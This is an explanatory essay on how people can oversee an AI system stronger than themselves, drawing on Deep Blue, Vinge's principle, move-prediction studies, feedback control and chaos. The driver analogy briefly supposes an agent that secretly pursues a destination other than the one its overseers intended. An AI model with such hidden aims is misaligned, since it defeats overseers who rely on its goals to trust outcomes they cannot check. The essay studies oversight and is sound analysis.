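# Trusting an AI system whose single decisions its overseers can neither predict nor judge

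## What is lost, and what is kept, when a system outperforms its overseers?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system usually means that a person or organisation is responsible for what the system does, watches it work, and steps in when something goes wrong. This is easiest when the person is better at the job than the machine. A bookkeeper can check software that sorts receipts because she could sort them herself. Once the software is better at the job than she is, she can no longer check a choice by asking what she would have done. Chess programs reached that point in the 1990s. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, wherever they outperform the people who assign the work.

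The *overseer* is the person or group responsible for a system's behaviour. Here, the overseer is always worse than the system at the task. A *decision* is one action the system takes towards a result, such as a move in a game. The *outcome* is the result of a long series of decisions, such as a won game or a finished project. The *horizon* is how long a task runs, in time or in number of decisions, before anyone can judge its outcome. A chess game is over in an afternoon, while a company's plan for a new product may have a horizon of years.

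The standard example is Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, becoming the first machine to defeat a reigning world champion in a six-game match, according to Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that if machines could only do exactly what somebody had told them to do, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to write a table with a move for every position that could come up. There are far too many chess positions for that. Even a finished table would have played no better than its writers, because it would have held only the moves they thought good.

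Deep Blue's developers were not good enough at chess to judge its moves. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell, the best player on the team, said he had played at expert level as a teenager, "which is short of master". His colleague Joseph Hoane admitted that any cheap commercial program could easily beat him.

So the Deep Blue team wrote a procedure for finding moves. Starting from the current position, the machine worked through the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It covered every line to a depth of up to 12 ply (a ply is one move by one side) and followed some lines further. An evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a score, rated the positions at the end of each line, and the machine played the move with the best score it could count on against good replies. Deep Blue also had something like a small part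 of the impossible table, an opening book of prepared moves for the start of the game. The team could look up the machine's next move only while the game stayed in the book.

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account, the programmers gave up predicting the machine's moves in particular positions but kept a justified confidence that they would *tend* to steer the game towards positions that the rules count as wins.

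It is easy to overstate how much Deep Blue's team knew about whether it would win. Deep Blue had played Kasparov in February 1996 and lost 4–2 after winning the opening game. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview from three weeks after the match, the team told Horgan that some people had predicted six straight wins for Kasparov and others a large margin for the machine. Greater strength doesn't guarantee a win either, because, as Campbell pointed out to Spicer, a grandmaster who makes no mistakes will probably draw against any opponent. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) state the limit more carefully in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They write that nobody can determine by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, though an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

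That is a reason to distinguish the outcome from the *aim*, which is whatever a system's decisions are in fact directed at. Deep Blue had the same aim in the games it lost as in the games it won. A system's aim can also differ from what its overseers intended. In chess the two can't easily differ by much, because the rules define winning exactly and the programmers could write that definition into the machine, but most work has no such definition.

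### Predicting a decision, judging it, directing it

People who complain that they have lost control of a system may mean quite different things. *Predicting* a decision means saying in advance which one the system will make. *Judging* it means telling afterwards whether it was good. *Directing* it means being able to replace it with another. Here, an overseer who can predict a system's decisions has local predictability, and one who can judge each decision on its merits and approve or replace it has local control.

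Predicting a decision, judging it and being able to change it are separate abilities. In chess, a beginner with a copy of the opening book can predict the next move without knowing whether it is good, and a grandmaster in the audience can judge the move but can't change it.

The end of the first game between Kasparov and Deep Blue in 1996 shows how people can judge a move they failed to predict. Kasparov was trying to checkmate Deep Blue, and the natural response was to defend. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, said a human player would have been scared. Deep Blue could ignore the threat because its search had covered every move of the attack and it was one step ahead. An onlooker who expected a defensive move would have guessed wrong. But Deep Blue also printed its principal line, the sequence of best moves it had found for both sides. A reasonable player could play through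 that line and see that Kasparov's attack would arrive too late.

That judgement is limited because the printed line gives Kasparov only one reply at each turn. It doesn't show whether he had a better reply elsewhere in the search, which Campbell put at something like 20 billion moves. "It's hard to explain what it did," Campbell told Horgan, and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the machine's predecessor, added that the team could see only one line. When the threats are few and direct, a person can work out the missing replies by hand. An onlooker who is too weak a player to do that, or who is looking at a quieter position where a move pays off through many small possibilities, can neither predict the move nor judge it.

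Even strong players can struggle to tell a machine's good moves from its mistakes. After his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov wrote that the machine had refused a position with a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Nautilus, *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*, 2014). He and others also accused IBM of cheating. Another explanation is that a bug produced one strange move, which unsettled Kasparov. When an interviewer for CIO asked Campbell about this theory, he was not sure it was valid. It is plausible only because a bug and a deep idea can look much the same to an opponent. Professional Go players also thought DeepMind's program AlphaGo was making mistakes when it was playing better than they could tell, according to an account on the Future of Life Institute's site.

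Deep Blue's team kept some authority to direct the machine throughout. The machine never accepted draws, but under the rules its team could accept one on its behalf. In the fifth game of 1996, Kasparov offered a draw at around move 23, the team turned it down, and Kasparov went on to win. Hoane later called the refusal the only human error of the match. Campbell denied that it was an error, and Tan said that nothing at that stage had indicated which side stood better. The team had full power over this decision but little to base it on. They could also change the program between games, but were reluctant to because they had no time to test changes thoroughly.

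When a system outperforms its overseers, they must lose the ability to predict its exact decisions. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. This argument is known as Vinge's principle, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states it for Deep Blue. No similar argument shows that overseers must also lose the ability to judge a system's decisions, and in the 1996 position that ability remained for a while.

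### Knowing the destination without knowing the turns

A person can predict the outcome of a process without being able to predict its steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of visiting a distant city, where a local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he can predict before getting into the car that they will arrive at the airport. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn would be different.

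Ordinary forecasting does not work like this. An astronomer who wants to know where the planets will be starts from where they are and runs the model forward, so that the forecast passes through every stage on the way. The passenger skips the stages and does not even need the starting point. What he does need is a set of beliefs about the driver:

- the friend wants him to make the flight;
- the friend is a good enough planner to get him there;
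- the friend knows enough about the city to find the way.

Each of these beliefs can be false while the others are true. A friend who knows every street but secretly wants the visit to last another week will drive skillfully to somewhere else. A devoted friend who cannot plan will set off too late. A devoted and sensible friend who has just moved to the city may get lost. Yudkowsky notes that the last belief is a little different in kind, because it concerns a relation between the driver and the place. So the same driver could deserve full confidence at home and much less abroad.

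No amount of competence makes a system want what its overseers want. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this by distinguishing skill at predicting the world from skill at steering it. Minds that are very good at predicting will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to check them against, but minds that are very good at steering will often steer toward different destinations. For example, two excellent drivers should agree on how long the road to the airport takes, but you can't tell from their agreement where either of them wants to go.

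A belief about the outcome can have content even if it implies nothing about the steps. Yudkowsky considers the worry that such a belief is empty, using chess as his example. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and would guess the same move for both in any given position. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win games between them, and the results can prove him wrong.

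Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a chess player who estimates, at each turn, how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each of them 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents at every turn, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance of beating RandomBlue. Her confidence that Deep Blue will win therefore comes from knowing that it looks for winning moves, not from her forecasts of single moves.

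### Good behaviour act by act, and good behaviour by consequences

The makers of most machines are never in this position. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, whose designer imagines what the heating element will do to a slice of bread and decides each of the machine's actions in advance. The purpose of making toast is in the designer's mind but is not represented in the toaster, so if someone puts a cloth in the slot, the toaster does the same things and the cloth may catch fire. Nuclear engineers plan in the same way but more elaborately. They imagine valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and they design the reactor so that none of these events is catastrophic.

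In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and that it won by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second. The comparison may be fair as a remark about whether the machine thought like a person, but it fails as a guide to oversight, because Deep Blue's overseers could not predict its moves the way an owner can predict when an alarm clock will ring.

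The rules of chess specify which individual moves are legal, and a child can check that a bishop has moved along a diagonal. No rules can specify in the same way which moves are good, because that depends entirely on what happens afterwards. Giving up the queen, for example, is a blunder in one position and wins the game in another.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same problem, with more at stake, for an AI system that works across many fields and meets situations that neither its designers nor its users imagined. They compare it to humans, who do millions of different things to feed themselves. No short description would cover all these behaviours, although they all serve the same result. They argue that good behaviour for such a general system has to be specified in terms such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This specification is effective only if the system,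 unlike a toaster, works out the consequences of its own actions.

The argument allows rules about single acts alongside the rule about consequences. The friend driving to the airport must stop at red lights, and a passenger who doesn't know the city can see whether he does, though the friend could stop at every one and still drive to the wrong airport.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this puts the builder in an awkward position. They compare the builder to an aircraft engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will fly by flapping its wings or by filling itself with helium, but who assures everyone that the design is very safe. They find it hard to see what other guarantee could exist for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems, but they insist that the assurance rest on verifying what the system is trying to do. Without that verification, the engineer is like an alchemist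 who promises that the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold but cannot say how.

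## Why can an overseer not predict a stronger player's next move?

Vinge's principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science-fiction writer who met the problem while writing. After selling "Bookworm, Run!" in the 1960s, he wanted to follow it with a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. In his 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers*, he recalled that he never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a mind greater than his own reaches a point where extrapolation stops working.

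Vinge's conclusion was much broader than a claim about next moves. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". You could explain the 21st century to Mark Twain in a day or two, he said, but never to a goldfish. Others doubted that it would be so completely unintelligible. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's reply that people will build the first superintelligences and can probably influence what they value, so anyone who knew those values could make a fair guess at what the world would become.

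Yudkowsky kept Vinge's point about actions and dropped the claim about everything else. His essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) holds that a clever opponent's actions are unpredictable in a special way, unlike noise, because the result of those actions remains predictable. *Vingean uncertainty* is the name for this state of mind, in which a person is unsure of a capable agent's next action and confident of where its actions will lead. The argument that the next action must be uncertain runs as follows:

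1. Suppose a weaker player could name, in every position, the move that a stronger player would make.
2. Anyone who can name a chess move can also play it.
3. The weaker player could therefore play the stronger player's move in every position.
4. Two players who make the same move in every position are equally strong.
5. These two are not equally strong, so there must be positions in which the weaker player cannot name the stronger player's move.

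Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses a proof by contradiction to argue that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even knowing its final goals. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

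### What the proof rules out

The proof shows that the weaker player can't predict the stronger player's moves "precisely and consistently", but she might still predict most of them. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that better-than-random prediction remains possible. His proof gives no figure for how many moves she must miss. But if she missed only when two moves were equally good, she could play the moves she predicted and do as well as the stronger player. Some of her misses must therefore come in positions where the choice affects the result.

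A few wrong predictions may be enough to lose a game of chess for a forecaster who plays the moves she predicts, because one serious mistake can lose it. If she predicted 95% of a stronger player's moves correctly and her errors fell at random, she would get at least one wrong in about 87% of games lasting 40 moves.

The proof also assumes that the overseer predicts by thought alone. With a second Deep Blue, she could enter the position and read off the move (provided the program had no random element) without being any better at chess. Arbital allows for this by saying that the programmer gives up predicting the moves "without machine aid". A reader commented there that a person could in principle carry out Deep Blue's whole computation on paper, so perhaps the machine is only faster than us. That seems right in principle, but nobody can predict a move that way before the game is over. At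 one minute per position, a person would need some 380 years, without sleep, to get through the 200 million positions that Deep Blue searched in a second.

An overseer can predict what a piece of software will do by running a copy of it, which isn't possible with a human expert. Running the copy takes as much computing as the decision itself, and it shows what the system will do but not whether that is wise. Outside a board game, the copy also needs the same inputs as the original. Arbital notes that someone approving the design of a new agent doesn't know exactly what the agent will sense.

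Yampolskiy presents his proof alongside two older ideas from the theory of computation. According to Rice's theorem, no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. According to Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, some programs behave in such complex ways that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. Both ideas apply to programs regardless of how intelligent they are, so they are not versions of Vinge's principle. Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out proving things about a particular program.

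An overseer who cannot predict a move can often still predict some of its features. She can be sure that Deep Blue's next move will be legal, and nearly sure that it will not lose a piece for nothing. But if Deep Blue leaves a bishop where Kasparov can take it, she may be unable to see what the machine gets in return, and then she can't use the second prediction to rule the move out. Predictions that refer only to fixed limits are easier to use. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that even in a world run by superhuman AI, people could rule out some futures because the laws of physics forbid them.

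The argument applies only where a stronger player can exist. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too. The human might still fail to guess which of several equally good squares the opponent will choose, but not for lack of skill. The argument also assumes that anyone who can name an action can perform it. This holds in chess but not in tennis, where a spectator could predict every one of a champion's serves without being able to serve that way.

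Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, but the proof supports this only with the further premise that nobody can guarantee a system's safety without predicting its exact actions. He weakens that premise by remarking that we can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

### Skill, missing information and chance

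Vinge's principle concerns unpredictability that comes from greater skill, but a person may fail to predict an action for other reasons. The passenger on the way to the airport can't foresee the turns because he doesn't know the city, though he may be a better driver than his friend. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, which is random and involves no skill. These cases differ in what would improve the forecast. A map would help the passenger. Chess players already see the whole board, so they would need longer analysis or a stronger player to consult. Nothing would help with the die. AI agents can be unpredictable for all of these reasons at once, since many also vary from one run to the next.

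An overseer who lacks information can lose more than the ability to predict. In the summary of the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

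In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But he could not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because he would not know the facts that explain why it works. He could neither predict the decision to build one nor judge it.

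A system can also be worse than its overseers and still be unpredictable. Arbital describes a program that searches a part of the possibilities that humans have difficulty searching, but that may be less competent than a human overall. Most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Chess machines always searched differently from people. *Chess and Informatics* (Regan, 2017) quotes Hsu, of the Deep Blue team, and his colleagues, who wrote in 1990 that their computer "reaches the same ends by different means". A program could also reach worse ends by different means. So an overseer should not infer that a system knows better than she does just because it keeps surprising her.

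### RandomBlue and the meaning of a surprise

RandomBlue is a player that draws its moves at random from your own forecast of Deep Blue's, so your forecasts for the two opponents are identical. Their results can still differ, because Deep Blue chooses its moves by skill and RandomBlue chooses by chance.

Suppose your opponent has two moves, one that wins and one that loses, and you cannot work out which is which. You give each move a probability of one half, whether you are playing Deep Blue or RandomBlue. But you expect Deep Blue to win, because it can work out which move wins, and RandomBlue to win only half the time, because it tosses a coin. If RandomBlue has to get ten such choices right to win the game, its chance is about one in a thousand.

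Your forecast of the move is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but only Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good. This can happen only because you can't work out every consequence of the rules. Someone who could would know which move won and would give it a probability of 100% when forecasting Deep Blue. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the forecast's probabilities, would then play that move every time.

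A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that we can also know where a pinball will end up without knowing its path, yet we don't call gravity intelligent. Another reader gave an answer that seems right. You can prove that the ball will reach the bottom from the odds of each bounce alone, but to conclude that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the odds of each of his moves.

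*Expected Creative Surprises* describes a forerunner of RandomBlue that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities in Yudkowsky's forecasts of Kasparov's moves. Yudkowsky wrote that it would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening the game by advancing the king's knight's pawn two squares. Commenters objected that this was inconsistent, because if he was sure that Kasparov would never make the move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the randomised player would never make it either. They are right about blunders that the forecaster can recognise, but the objection doesn't apply to blunders he can't recognise. In the example with two moves, he has no better forecast to switch to.

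Another commenter claimed, without proof, that the resulting player would be extremely strong if Kasparov supplied the probabilities. That is plausible, because a forecaster who understands chess better puts less weight on bad moves. RandomBlue's weakness therefore roughly measures how much less you understand chess than Deep Blue does.

The two opponents also call for opposite reactions to a strange move. Suppose you think a certain move looks poor and give it only a 5% chance of being strong. Suppose too that Deep Blue would play it half the time if it were strong (there may be other strong moves) and once in a thousand times if it were poor. You would then expect to see it about 2.6% of the time. When Deep Blue does play it, the chance that the move is strong becomes

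(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 96%.

RandomBlue also plays the move 2.6% of the time, but equally often whether the move is strong or poor. You learn nothing about the move's quality from its choice, so you still think that the move is probably a mistake and that you will win sooner than you had hoped. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. By that measure, at least for beliefs about the move's quality, Deep Blue's move is very surprising and RandomBlue's is not surprising at all, although you thought both equally unlikely.

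How likely a strange move is to be a strong one depends heavily on how reliable the player is. If Deep Blue played such poor moves one time in 20 instead of one time in a thousand, the 96% would fall to about 34%. According to the disputed story about the 1997 match, a bug made Deep Blue choose one move more or less at random, as RandomBlue would. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt thought this sounded like idle speculation, because Hsu's book would surely have mentioned it.

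### How often can anyone guess the move?

Chess websites hold records of hundreds of millions of games, so researchers can count how often one player's choice matches another's. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted games from the site Lichess by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525, and a tenth of the players were above 2000. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the first five moves by each player, to avoid memorised openings, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the player's clock. That left roughly 500,000 positions for each band of 100 rating points.

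They then compared the human's move in each position with the choice of several programs. Stockfish is a traditional engine that searches ahead as Deep Blue did, and they tested it at various depth limits. Leela is an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, and they tested versions from different stages of its training. They also built Maia, which has a design like Leela's but learned from human games to predict what a human would play. The table gives each program's highest rate of matching the human's move, and the rating band in which it occurred.

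| Program | Highest match with human moves | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, early version | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) reports that a player has more than 30 possible moves per turn on average, so a blind guess would be right about 3% of the time. Good amateurs, rated 1900, chose the same move as the strongest Leela 46% of the time. They were choosing their own moves, not forecasting Leela's, so the figure only suggests how accurate a forecast might be. It is far better than chance but still far from certain, which Vinge's principle allows. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also ran tests on players rated up to 2500 and found that strong engines' moves match those of strong players better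 than those of weaker ones.

The results are harder to reconcile with some stronger claims attached to the principle. Yampolskiy's rule of thumb is that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence, and Arbital writes that we become less sure of a program's next move as we become more confident of its power. Yet the humans matched the strongest Leela's moves far more often than those of the early version, which still played close to randomly. They also matched Stockfish's moves more often at depth 15 than at depth 5. A decent amateur can often see why a strong player's moves are good, whereas a very weak player might move anywhere on the board.

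The comparison is biased because all the positions came from games between ordinary players. An engine that plays a whole game steers it into positions of its own choosing, where people may find its moves harder to guess.

The Maia model of players rated 1100 chose the same move as the strongest version of Leela 57% of the time. Leela and Stockfish at depth 15 are both far stronger than those players, but they agreed only 47% of the time. This may be partly because Maia and Leela share much of their design. Maia also models the typical weak player, which leaves out the slips that each real player makes. Still, two excellent players can disagree on more than half of their moves, so a failure to predict a move is poor evidence of a gap in skill.

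Vinge's principle concerns predicting a stronger player, but most research on move prediction uses strong programs to predict weaker humans. The best of these programs have improved slowly. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even with both players' ratings and the recent history of the game, its model Maia-3 predicts only 57.1% of human moves on a test set of 884,049 positions from fast online games. On the same positions, the original Maia scores 51.6% and the previous best model, Allie, scores 55.9%.

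The principle does not explain those misses, because it does not cover whether a strong player can predict a weak one. Playing well and predicting well are different skills. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let Maia search ahead, which is crucial to the strength of engines like it, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Players of different strength also choose different moves in the same position, and Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argue in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that counting exact matches penalises natural variation. When they modelled 16 world champions, adding a limited search made their program match fewer exact moves but, by their own measure, come closer to each champion's style. In this case, a player's style was easier to capture than the exact moves. Moves also do not simply become harder to predict as skill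 rises. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), which used simple statistics of move sequences, reports that accuracy drops most for novices and experts.

An overall rate also does not show which moves were predicted correctly. All the models McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared were more accurate when one move was much better than the rest, often because that move was obvious, such as recapturing a piece. An overseer could correctly predict hundreds of such moves and learn little about whether she would foresee the few that decide the game.

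In all of these tests, the forecaster sees the real position before every move. An overseer who has to predict at the start what a system will do cannot correct her forecast after each step. If each prediction had a 57.1% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of predicting ten moves in a row correctly would be about 1 in 270.

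## How can an outcome be predictable when the steps are not?

Someone who tries to predict every move in a long series will almost certainly get one wrong. She may still be able to predict the result if the system keeps checking its progress and correcting its course. A thermostat is a simple example of such a system.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in predicting a result without its steps, and told Yudkowsky to learn some control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats and autopilots. If the commenter sets a room thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the temperature as far ahead as he likes. He doesn't know when the heating will go on and off, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He can only predict that it will run more at night than by day, and less when friends bring their computers round for a party.

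A thermostat works by *feedback*, which means that each action depends on the current state. It measures the temperature and turns the heating on if the room is too cold or off if it is too warm. It needs no information about causes, because a frost, an open window and the departure of the last guest all lower the reading and get the same response. Feedback also corrects the thermostat's own mistakes. If the heating stays on too long, the next reading is too high and the thermostat turns the heating off.

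The commenter's explanation was that such a system picks its actions to produce the result, so we can predict the result without knowing the actions, as long as we know that something there can pick them. He added that we can therefore recognise a control system inside a sealed box by seeing that the result stays the same while the actions vary.

Some processes let a forecaster skip the steps without any feedback. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute. After 100 minutes it shows heads, and nobody needs to imagine the 99 minutes in between. The commenter pointed out that astronomers skip stages too. They describe a planet's orbit round the Sun by a few numbers, correct for the pull of other planets, and calculate its position on a distant date directly. But these methods also predict any stage in between, such as the coin's face after 37 minutes, whereas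 nobody has a rule for predicting whether the boiler will be on at three in the morning next Thursday.

Feedback can even make a careful step-by-step forecast misleading. Another commenter brought up interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest error a calculation could have accumulated. Some calculations start from a rough guess and improve it repeatedly until it settles on the answer. Each round can widen the range of possible error, but it also removes most of the error left by the round before. The final range may therefore be huge even though the answer is accurate. An overseer who adds up everything that could go wrong in a long task will overestimate the error in the same way if the system corrects its errors as it goes. If the system doesn't correct them, she is right to add them up, and the errors of AI agents can compound in this way.

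The thermostat, the driver on the way to the airport and Kasparov at the chessboard all use feedback. The commenter thought they were the same case, but they differ in what an onlooker can check along the way. A thermostat always moves the temperature towards 20°C, and anyone with a thermometer can watch this happen. A driver may head away from the airport to reach a faster road, and a chess player may give up a queen. When a system plans ahead like this, a step that looks like a setback may be progress, so the overseer has no measure like temperature to show how much of the job is left.

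### Why steady results need varied actions

If a heating system ran for the same eight hours every day, its operation would be perfectly predictable, but the room would be freezing in some weeks and stuffy in others. A good thermostat moves the unpredictability from the room's temperature to the boiler. You could learn a lot about the weather from a month's log of when the boiler ran, but almost nothing from the temperature readings for the same month.

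Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), turned this into the *law of requisite variety*. Variety here means the number of different states that something can be in, which people usually measure on a logarithmic scale. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcome. K is buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a response, such as thick walls. Variety is measured on a logarithmic scale, so subtracting varieties amounts to dividing numbers of states. If a room faces 12 kinds of weather, the heating has three settings and the walls absorb nothing, the room will have at least four different temperatures. To keep it at one temperature,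 the heating needs 12 settings.

This holds only if, at any one setting, different kinds of weather always produce different temperatures. If one response deals with many disturbances, a regulator can manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web warns against a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. That version leaves out K and is false in general. A bacterium looking for food has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, but it copes with many kinds of poison and opportunity because random movement usually takes it somewhere better.

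A thermostat also has only two actions, on and off, but it can switch repeatedly. Eight on-or-off choices in a row allow 256 sequences, and the bulk of the room smooths out the temperature changes that the switching causes.

The law also gives only the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs. A regulator with enough responses can still choose the wrong ones, particularly if it knows little about what it faces. Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* relates the law to Claude Shannon's information theory theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove from a noisy message. The comparison suits control well because a regulator can cancel only the disturbances it finds out about.

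For example, suppose a quantity starts at zero, and at each step a random push moves it up or down by 1 with equal probability. If nobody intervenes, the pushes partly cancel, but the quantity still wanders. Its standard deviation after *n* steps is √*n*. After 100 steps that is 10, and the quantity will be at least 10 away from zero more than a third of the time.

If we now add a controller that measures the quantity after each push and moves it back to zero, the quantity is never more than 1 away from zero, whether after 100 steps or a million. The controller needs two different actions because there are two different pushes. If it had to do the same thing every time, the quantity would keep wandering as before.

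Suppose an observer knows exactly how the controller works but can't see the pushes. Each action is equally likely to be up or down, so she has a one in two chance of guessing it and about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of guessing all 100. Yet she can predict that the quantity will be within 1 of zero at the hundredth step. The controller keeps it there by cancelling random pushes, so its actions must be as unpredictable as the pushes.

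Vinge's principle doesn't apply here, because the observer lacks information rather than skill. A child could do everything the controller does, and anyone who saw the pushes could work out every action.

The controller also needs information. If it detected only every second push and never measured the quantity itself, it would cancel only 50 of the first 100 pushes, and the quantity's standard deviation would then be about 7.

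Late information can be worse than none. Suppose the controller's reading is two steps out of date, and it cancels whatever the old reading shows. A single push of 1 then sends the quantity through 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. The swings keep growing, and by the twentieth step the quantity is 14 away from zero. People do something similar in a shower with a long pipe, when they turn the tap further because the water is still cold and then get scalded. A better controller would allow for the corrections it had already made, but it still couldn't cancel a push until the push appeared in its reading.

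### How a small edge adds up

In a chess match, the outcome can be predictable even if no game has any influence on the next. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference *d* between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a 400-point advantage this is 10/11. Suppose for simplicity that there are no draws, so that 10/11 is the chance of winning. The stronger player then loses one game in 11, which nobody would call rare. To lose an 11-game match, though, she has to lose at least six of the games. The chance of that is

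Σ C(11, *k*) (1/11)^*k* (10/11)^(11−*k*), summed over *k* from 6 to 11,

which comes to about 1 in 5,700. Draws would probably make an upset rarer still, since some of the weaker player's wins would turn into half points.

The winner of a long match is easier to predict than the winner of a single game because the stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Even a slight edge therefore almost always outweighs luck if the match is long enough. A player who wins 55% of games wins 63% of 11-game matches, about 84% of 101-game matches, and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

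All this depends on losses being survivable. If a single loss eliminates the player with the 400-point advantage, her chance of getting through 11 games is (10/11)¹¹, or about 35%. A longer series lowers her chance of success under this rule, whereas it raises her chance of winning a match decided by total score.

The calculation also treats the games as independent. If the weaker player discovers an opening that his opponent always mishandles, he can use it repeatedly, and his advantage then accumulates over the games instead of hers.

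Both effects occur in a single game of chess. A strong player looks at the actual position before each move, whether or not she expected it, and has many chances to choose a slightly better move than her opponent. But one serious mistake can lose the game, so she is less likely to win a single game than a match.

### The pinball and the flippers

Some environments magnify small errors so quickly that nobody can predict what will happen far ahead. For AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger used a simplified game of pinball to show that chaos limits what any intelligence can do.

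Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are *L* = 5 cm wide. A ball bounces between the discs without losing speed, and the aim is to keep it there as long as possible.

Two balls travel on parallel paths, a tiny distance *x* apart. They hit the curved disc at slightly different points, where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least *x*/*R*. The bounce doubles this difference, because a ball leaves a surface at the same angle it arrived at. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least 2*Lx*/*R* apart, which is 5*x* with these measurements.

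So any uncertainty about the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm (a factor of 5¹²), which is more than the radius of a disc. If two balls started an atom's width apart, one could then hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it.

The rules of this game are simple geometry, so a better mathematician has no advantage. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about four bounces. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also limits how far better measurement can help, because measuring the position more precisely than an atom's width makes the velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast about as fast. AI Impacts allows that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than we can after eight bounces, but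 after 12 it would do no better than anyone else.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Professional players mostly catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic, because a ball that comes out of the bumpers in an unknown direction may drop straight between the flippers and be lost.

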